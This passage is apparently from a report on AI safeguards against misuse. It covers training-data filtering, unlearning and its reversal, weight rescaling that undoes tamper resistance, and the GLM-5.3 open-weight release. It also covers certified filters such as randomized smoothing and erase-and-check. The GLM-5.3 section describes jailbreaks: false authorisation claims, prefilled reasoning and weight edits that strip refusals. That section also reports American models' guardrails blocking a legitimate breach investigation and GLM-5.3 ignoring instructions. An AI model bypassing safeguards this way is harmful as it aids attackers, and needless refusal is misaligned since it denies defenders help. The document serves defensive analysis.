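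Those studies suggested that a model must see bad behaviour in training to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to attitudes but not to technical knowledge. A model can be insulting with ordinary words that appear in millions of harmless documents, and it can try to comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular fact. But the steps of a difficult laboratory procedure are precise, and only a small share of documents contain them. If a filter catches those documents, the model has few other places to learn the steps.

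Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment supports this distinction. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. Its task was easy, because it only had to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar. Recognising an insult is harder, since all the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable. The document-filtered model did badly, however, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

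The filtered models could recognise unfamiliar text only coarsely. They were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who had removed both from the training data could not easily train a model to treat them differently.

Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics, because a model can learn much of what it needs about a narrow topic from related material. They leave open whether filtering can help prevent hacking, since attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

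### DETER: using the removed documents against the model

A developer can remove dangerous documents from the training data and still use them as examples of what the model should fail to predict. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this throughout pretraining, again with medicine in place of a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training tokens, and used the most medical quarter of this material as the negative examples.

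Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the model's error in predicting text. After every 50 such steps, DETER takes one step that increases its error on medical text. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}}(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

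where $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$, set to 3 or 5 in the main experiments, makes the medical step larger. Methods that apply this reversed step to a finished model often damage its general ability. During pretraining, the ordinary steps that follow can repair much of the damage.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model to the unfiltered model's error on such papers.

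| Weights | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering alone. DETER's advantage grew with model size, while unlearning was about as hard to undo as filtering at every size. The largest DETER model lost more biology knowledge than the document-filtered one but less than the token-filtered one, and its general ability hardly changed.

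Two million tokens is still a tiny amount of text, perhaps 1.5 million words or a few hundred medical papers, and about 0.01% of what the model processed in pretraining. The number of tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's error is also an incomplete measure. On medical questions, the DETER models still scored below the document-filtered ones at the end of a longer attack, but by then the token-filtered models scored about the same as DETER. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and nobody has yet tried the method on a hazardous subject or a large model.

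A model's ignorance at release does not reliably show how well it will resist an attack. In one of their variants, the ordinary and reversed steps shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The finished model was far worse at medical text, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

### Filters in models of genes and proteins

Developers also filter the training data of models that process biological sequences instead of language. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how robust this filtering was in the version with 7 billion weights.

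The researchers fine-tuned the model on a group of related viruses but withheld one species. Within an hour of computing on a single graphics processor, the model predicted that species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they withheld a whole genus, the next larger group, the model improved only modestly in one test and not significantly in another. An attacker may therefore not need data on the exact virus that a filter removed, but does need data on its close relatives.

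Some of the knowledge was usable without any fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues could use Evo 2's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins about as well as a model trained without filtering could. Evo 2 had presumably learned patterns from permitted organisms that also apply to viruses, and a filter for viral sequences cannot remove those patterns.

These tests could not show how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for protein models by training their own filtered and unfiltered versions, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. One score measured how well a model ranked mutations by their effects in laboratory tests, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. From the smallest model to the largest, this score rose by 0.196 on viral proteins without the filter and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins,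 it rose by 0.232 and 0.231. As with language models, filtering removed more capability from larger models and did little harm outside the filtered subject.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. This took three to six times as much computing power as fine-tuning a model with 650 million weights, so the cost might become substantial for much larger models. The dollar figures exclude the work of finding the data, which for proteins is mostly public.

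Maiwald and colleagues were more encouraged by the results of removing only some families of viruses. This weakened the models mostly on those families, and the models did not readily fill the gap by generalising from other viruses. Controlling access to data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore strengthen a filter, if the data is not already in circulation. Wei's results suggest that such controls would also have to cover close relatives of those viruses.

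### Does missing information guarantee slow relearning?

Most of the case for filtering depends on the difference between hidden and missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) accept this difference but deny that it guarantees any particular level of resistance to tampering. They describe the difference using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model's output has zero mutual information with the correct answers, no analysis of the output can reveal anything about those answers.

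A model that has never been trained on a task can sometimes learn it in a single step. Suppose the input $x$ is either $-1$ or $1$, and the correct answer is $x$ itself. The model computes $ax$, and its only weight, $a$, starts at 0, so it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. If its error is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, the gradient at $a=0$ is $-1$, so one training step of size 1 changes $a$ to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model learns this quickly because its input already has a useful form. A language model that has learned permitted biology well might similarly need little training to learn some of what a filter left out.

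How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights represent what it computes. Suppose a model's output is the product $ab$ of two weights. The pairs $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both give 1, so no user could tell the two models apart. In training, though, each weight moves in proportion to the other. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the output, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the output by approximately

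$$-\eta\,g\,(a^2+b^2).$$

The factor in brackets is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the same step moves the second model's output 50 times as far.

Language models also contain sets of weights that affect the output only through their product. Someone with the files can rescale these weights in one pass, without data or training, and the model will give the same answers but learn at a different speed. A guarantee based only on a model's outputs would have to hold for the version that learns fastest, because an attacker can choose that one.

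Rosati and colleagues tried this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter on WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates, and repeated each run with three random orders of the questions. The table shows the average results for both models and a rescaled version of each.

| Model | Correct on the questions used in the attack | Correct on 100 other questions | Median updates to reach 60% on the attack questions |
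|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the questions used in the attack, rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage. The unfiltered model had trained on all the sensitive documents, yet slowing it down made it look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was simply an artefact of how the weights represented the model.

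Their experiment is too small to support that. On questions the models had not been trained on, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, compared with 14.7 points before rescaling. With only 100 such questions, the remaining gap could be chance or a real effect of the filter. The researchers also did not report results for an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster, which would be the fair comparison.

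The attack also used different training data. O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of scientific text and excluded questions that a model could guess from the answers, while Rosati and colleagues trained directly on the quiz and kept those questions in. The filtered model's 45.3% is almost exactly the score for always picking the longest answer, so the models may have partly learned how to take the test. Nobody has repeated the 10,000-step attack on a rescaled model.

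Rosati and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, limiting the finding to these runs and saying that filtering can still be useful. Rescaling does not change a model's answers, so someone who downloads a filtered model and only asks it questions gets no more from it than before. Rescaling also adds no facts, so an attacker still has to supply the missing biology.

The mathematical argument does not depend on the experiment's size, however, and it also applies to safeguards added after pretraining. In a single test on a small model that had undergone unlearning, rescaling cut the number of updates needed to restore the lost ability from 280 to 25. A developer who reports that a safeguard withstood a certain number of updates has tested only one of many equivalent versions of the model. The developer would need to look for the version that learns fastest before giving that number as a measure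 of resistance.

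## GLM-5.3: a capable open release and the removal of its refusals

Most published experiments on tampering used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and few of those models could have given a skilled criminal much help even without safeguards. GLM-5.3, by contrast, can find security flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to read data from a computer or take control of it. The Chinese company Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, launched the model in August 2026 and published its weights about two weeks later. Within days, outsiders had published versions that no longer refused harmful requests.

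### What its predecessor refused

Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, also with open weights, on 16 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly puts GLM-5.2 and another open model four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

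CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in two ways. It first sent 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, and it never refused. In each task, the model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and works on its own for up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can.

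The ten tasks involved no stated crime, and security engineers do the same work to show that a flaw is serious. A model trained to refuse requests that sound criminal will therefore help with the technical part of an attack if nobody mentions the crime. CAISI and UK AISI found the same gap in Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

When models also refuse the technical work, they hinder defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. But when Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, investigated a breach of its own systems that summer, the guardrails of leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used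 GLM-5.2 instead. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents the episode as evidence against the idea that strongly guarded closed models protect everyone from dangerous open ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its results don't cover any filters on Z.ai's hosted service. It left the model's refusals intact and calls the results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since people with the weights can remove the refusals.

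### Two weeks in August

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August, after training it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Citing the model's capabilities, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners would get access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

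Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The delay could still help defenders, because a partner with early access can look for flaws before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But two weeks is very little time to protect the people who use the software. The programmer jyn argues in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026) that installing fixes is harder than writing them, because critical systems often need physical access or a carefully staged update.

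*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Neither company set an end date for its restrictions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights. Its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, includes instructions for running it locally. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights. By 4 September, a version of Flash with its refusals removed was online.

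### Anthropic's test

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits commercially if customers and governments conclude that open models are dangerous. But anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and check the figures, which is impossible for most claims about closed models.

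GLM-5.3 refuses when asked directly to attack a critical system. The team tried three general ways around this refusal, 50 times each, in a simulated world. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the results with what an outsider could do to Claude through Anthropic's paid service.

| Way round the refusals | GLM-5.3 complied | Against Claude through the service |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the attack is an authorised exercise | 64% | Possible to try, but Claude refused |
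| Writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it | 92% | The service does not allow it |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | 100% | Impossible without the weights |

With 50 trials, the 64% rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, and 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of 94%. This uncertainty hardly matters, because an attacker can try again after a failed attempt.

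Fasano and colleagues write that the attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards, but an outsider could attempt only the first of the three, a false claim of authorisation. The result is some evidence that Claude resists such claims better than GLM-5.3 does. For the other two methods, it shows only that Anthropic controls the software around its model. The test does not suggest that Claude's refusals would be any harder to remove than GLM-5.3's if Claude's weights were public.

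False claims of authorisation are a problem for any model that helps with security work, because the model cannot verify them. A company that hosts the model can ask users for a contract or proof of identity, but nobody checks the users of a copy on a private server.

The simulation did not run any code. It measured whether the model would cooperate, not whether the attack would have worked (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

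### What it cost to remove the refusals

Editing the weights took Anthropic's team about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. This was their first attempt, and they estimate that a practised team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Before the edit, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused about 2% on one standard set of such requests, 3% on another and 12% on StrongREJECT, which STACK and TamperBench also used. It answered science questions as well as before.

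The low price fits earlier work showing that refusal training is shallow, but most of that work used small models, and tampering might have become much more expensive with size. Evidently, $4,400 is enough for a model as capable as GLM-5.3. That is more than the roughly $100 researchers have spent undoing safeguards in small models, but a criminal group or a government could easily afford it.

Most users don't have to pay to remove the refusals, because one person can edit the weights and publish the result. If 1,000 people download a version that cost $4,400 to make, the cost averages $4.40 each. Running the model is the larger expense. The full GLM-5.3 fills 141 files and needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker would probably rent. jyn estimates that Flash can run on equipment that costs between $5,000 and $15,000. In one session, Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working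 series of exploits after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices for hosted use, this would have cost $20.40.

Anthropic says that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it spent two weeks strengthening them. Vonk thinks both can be true, because whatever Z.ai built into the weights in those two weeks could be removed. The 64% figure suggests Z.ai should have made the model refuse more requests, since many careless or impulsive users will never edit any weights, but more refusals would not have prevented the third method from working.

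### Three scores on one benchmark

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model the most capable open-weight release so far at hacking, but about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic described GLM-5.3 as nearly equal to Mythos Preview. Both used ExploitBench, but their results seem hard to reconcile.

| Who ran the test | What counted | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
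|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partial credit for partial exploits | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only, every attempt | 50 of 410 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |

The same model gets 61% in one test and 12% in another because only the first gives partial credit. A model that often completes most of the steps towards an exploit but rarely the last one scores much higher when partial credit is given.

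The disagreement about how GLM-5.3 compares with American models is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic and CAISI compared it with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April and judged too dangerous to release publicly. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so matching Mythos Preview would still put it about four months behind. CAISI instead used the best model available by September. Both tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

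Repairing software mostly requires finding flaws, while attacking it also requires exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and verify known flaws, Z.ai reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* notes that GLM-5.3's lead disappears when the model has to build a working exploit.

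GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on GLM-5.2. In another of Anthropic's tests, on 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Irregular, a security research company, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

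### Testing the model without its refusals

If anyone can remove a safeguard for $1,200, tests with the safeguard in place show little about what a determined attacker could do with the model. OpenAI accepted this reasoning before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result, instead of testing whether it would refuse.

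OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, then trained it further in the two areas that worried the company most. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it used security competitions in which the model has to break into a target. OpenAI compared the resulting models with open models from other developers and with o3, its own closed model, which it had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, but the difference was too small to matter much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

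The two comparisons answer different questions. Write $\theta$ for the weights that the developer plans to release, $A$ for the set of modifications an attacker could afford, and $C(a(\theta))$ for how capable the model is in a dangerous subject after modification $a$. The worst case is

$$W=\max_{a\in A} C\big(a(\theta)\big).$$

The comparison with o3 tests whether $W$ is below a fixed limit $T$. The comparison with other open models measures how far $W$ exceeds $B$, the best that an attacker can already get from public weights. A developer might publish a model that fails the first test but passes the second, arguing that withholding it would deprive attackers of nothing.

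GLM-5.3 does badly on the second comparison. In Anthropic's test of 100 tasks, the best earlier GLM model had scored zero, and both CAISI and Irregular rate GLM-5.3 above every other open model they had tested. Whether it also exceeds an acceptable limit depends on where the limit is set, and companies and governments do not agree on that. Under either comparison, the developer gets no credit for refusals, however well it has trained them.

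### What a worst-case test can miss

A developer can only try some of the modifications in $A$, so the test finds a lower bound on $W$. OpenAI had more computing power and skill than most attackers, which makes the bound more convincing than usual. But a test in August 2025 could not include what attackers can do with the same weights over the following years. They can use better training methods and tools that did not exist at the release, and they can combine the model with others.

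The result is also limited to biology and hacking, the subjects Wallace and colleagues tested. It does not show how useful gpt-oss might be for fraud or harassment, where the damage may come from many small offences rather than one sophisticated attack.

Another weakness of comparing a new model with existing open models is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If developers accept a 5% improvement over the best open model each time, then after ten releases the best open model is 63% more capable than at the start, although no single release looked important. A fixed limit would prevent this, but developers would have to choose it before knowing which model will reach it, and keep to it even when a competitor does not.

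OpenAI tested its own model, which it wanted to publish. Other developers rarely report such tests, so outsiders usually have to run them after the release, when the results can no longer affect the decision to publish.

Even a perfect worst-case test measures what a model can do, not how much harm it will cause. Exploits also help people who repair software, and an attack needs more than an exploit. The public argument about GLM-5.3 has largely been about this difference between capability and harm.

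### How much harm has followed?

On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. No serious attack had been publicly traced to GLM-5.3. He said that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. In his view, the people who warned of a disaster were turning out to be wrong.

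This is a fair challenge to the strongest warnings. Lambert cites the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. But a month is a short time to plan and carry out a serious attack, let alone for others to discover it and publish who was responsible. Lambert accepts that a real answer will take years.

The lack of traced attacks is also weaker evidence about an open model than it would be about a closed one. A company that hosts a model can see its customers' requests, and Anthropic and other American labs publish reports about the attackers they find. Nobody has such records for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a private server. The victim may learn that someone broke in without learning which model the attacker used. Lambert notes that most of the known attacks involving AI have been publicly attributed to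 closed models, but this is partly to be expected if only closed models are monitored.

A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, and some commentators called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it". He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He also discusses an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. Lambert regards an exploit as only one step towards harm, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

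The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more worried, but he agrees in *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that there had been no major damage so far. He writes that this was because people testing security or reporting flaws had carried out most of the important break-ins, and that it would not last.

Both attackers and defenders use open systems. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 for defense. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

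Papadatos's point seems to me the most important one for judging the next few years, but it concerns speed more than openness.

Hospitals were slow to install security fixes before any of these models existed. An open release matters because it determines when attackers get the tool, and a two-week delay gives hospitals much less time to install fixes than a five-month delay.

### What others can do after the release

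Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3, but other organisations still have some influence over how easily people can get and use a modified copy. Model-sharing websites have the most direct control. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with their safeguards removed. The site could take such models down, which would make them harder to find for people with only a passing interest. Copies already downloaded would remain, and anyone with the original weights could make another. Security researchers also use these models, so a complete ban would hinder some defensive work.

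Few people own the hardware to run the full GLM-5.3, so companies that rent out computing power may have more influence over how people use it. These companies know who pays them and can close an account after a complaint, but they have no such influence over someone who runs Flash at home.

A business that offers GLM-5.3 to customers can add its own safeguards, including a downloadable guard model such as Shieldstral. Z.ai's licences do little to require this. The full model's licence requires some users to ask for authorisation, but only the very largest companies meet the threshold, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Flash is released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

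Governments have only begun to deal with the problem. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Under the Act's code of practice, developers of those more powerful models should build safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and should take the method of release into account. Refusals that someone can remove for $1,200 would be hard to defend under that standard.

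The Next Web reported in August that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of leading models did not cover open ones. Axios reported the same month that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to the Stanford researcher Graham Webster.

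Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open weights, and wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Iaso (2026) replies in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that this amounts to a ban. Most of the largest technology companies have backed an open letter against banning open models.

Who is right depends on what the test would measure. A developer could pass a test of how often a model refuses by training better refusals, which someone else could remove a few days after release. If the test instead measured the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a developer whose model failed would have to make it less capable or keep the weights private. That test would still allow open models, but only up to a certain level of capability.

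## Proofs, secret keys and sealed hardware

None of the safeguards described so far came with a proof that it would withstand attack. Developers tested them, but better attacks often got past them later. For some narrow kinds of attack, researchers can prove that a filter will withstand even an attacker who has its weights and knows exactly how it works.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier this kind of guarantee. To classify a picture, the program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes an attacker would make, so those changes have little effect on the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

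The noise in each of the picture's numbers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $p_A$ for the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left.

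Suppose a filter uses $\sigma=0.5$ and flags 90% of the noisy copies of an explicit picture, so $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. The two points on the bell curve are about 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is $0.25\times2.56$, or 0.64.

The proof starts from the fact that an attacker who changes the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, out of all those that flag 90% of the original copies, would flag the fewest of the moved ones. With two possible answers, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. It flags a share

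$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the moved copies, which stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example this limit is $0.5\times1.28$, or 0.64 again. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, and it holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights and the noise level. Athalye and colleagues had defeated randomised defences by targeting their average behaviour, but this guarantee covers the average behaviour itself. The operator only has to draw fresh noise each time, because an attacker who could predict the noisy copies could tailor an attack to them.

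In practice the operator can only estimate $p_A$, by running the filter on a limited number of copies. If the filter flags all 1,000 copies, the operator can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 with the same noise. The guarantee is modest even when the filter flags every copy, and it requires 1,000 runs of the filter.

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

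| Largest change covered | Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct without an attack | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A better attack cannot lower the figures in the last column, though it could lower the 47% that adversarial training achieved in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. But the guarantee covers only small changes. A change of size 0.64 could alter a single number in the picture by 163 of 255 brightness levels. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a small colour photograph, it would alter each by less than half a level. Cropping a picture or moving it one pixel to the side usually makes a much larger change that a viewer hardly notices. A smoothed filter would therefore have no guarantee against the ordinary photo edits that changed NeuralHash's codes.

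### Checking shorter versions of a prompt

Text needs a different kind of guarantee from images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. One well-known attack adds a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request so that the filter classifies it as safe. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense called erase-and-check. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If it flags any version, the program blocks the prompt.

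The proof takes only a few lines. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the filter flags text $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $E_i(x)$ be $x$ without its last $i$ tokens. Erase-and-check computes

$$\text{EC}(x)=\max_{0\le i\le d} h\big(E_i(x)\big).$$

Suppose an attacker adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. Removing exactly as many tokens as the attacker added leaves $P$, so $P$ is one of the versions that the filter checks. Therefore

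$$\text{EC}(P+\alpha)\ \ge\ h(P).$$

If the filter flags the request on its own, erase-and-check flags it with any such string attached, including strings that nobody has invented yet.

A tester can find the guaranteed detection rate just by running the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used two filters. Llama 2 with written instructions recognised 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model they trained for the task, recognised all 120 in its test set. Without the method, an automated attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero with only 12 added tokens.

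With up to 20 tokens erased, the program correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. These rates probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the harmless prompts, which ChatGPT wrote, included requests to describe the life of Marie Curie, which are easy to distinguish from requests for help with fraud. DistilBERT was also trained on 400 other requests from AdvBench, so its perfect score doesn't reliably show how well it would detect harmful requests from real users.

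Every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. Shortening can also make a harmless question look harmful, as when "How do I kill a process that has stopped responding?" is cut to "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts and telling Llama 2 to treat incomplete requests as harmless.

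The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token prompt and up to six added tokens, the program needs 7 checks if the added tokens are all at the end, 586 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and about 1.27 billion if they can be scattered. In tests with DistilBERT on much shorter prompts, checking for scattered additions took 0.3 seconds for two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

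Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions that skip most of the checks. One, which tests a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds each. But these versions have no guarantee, and the test attacks targeted the classifier alone, so an attack designed against them might succeed more often.

Even the full method covers only added text. If an attacker rewords the request, translates it or splits it over several messages, the prompt no longer contains the original, so erasing tokens won't recover it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the persuasive rewordings in the STACK experiment. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. They also don't guarantee that harmless prompts altered to look harmful will pass the filter, arguing that users have no reason to make such changes. Shi and colleagues have since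 shown with altered photographs that someone else may have a reason to make a user's harmless prompts look harmful.

### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter, however clever, can handle every disguise if it has to be much faster than the model it guards.

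Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long time to solve, however many computers work on it. The best-known version dates from 1996. Its maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and publishes both. The solution is

$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n ,$$

the remainder after squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and dividing by $n$.

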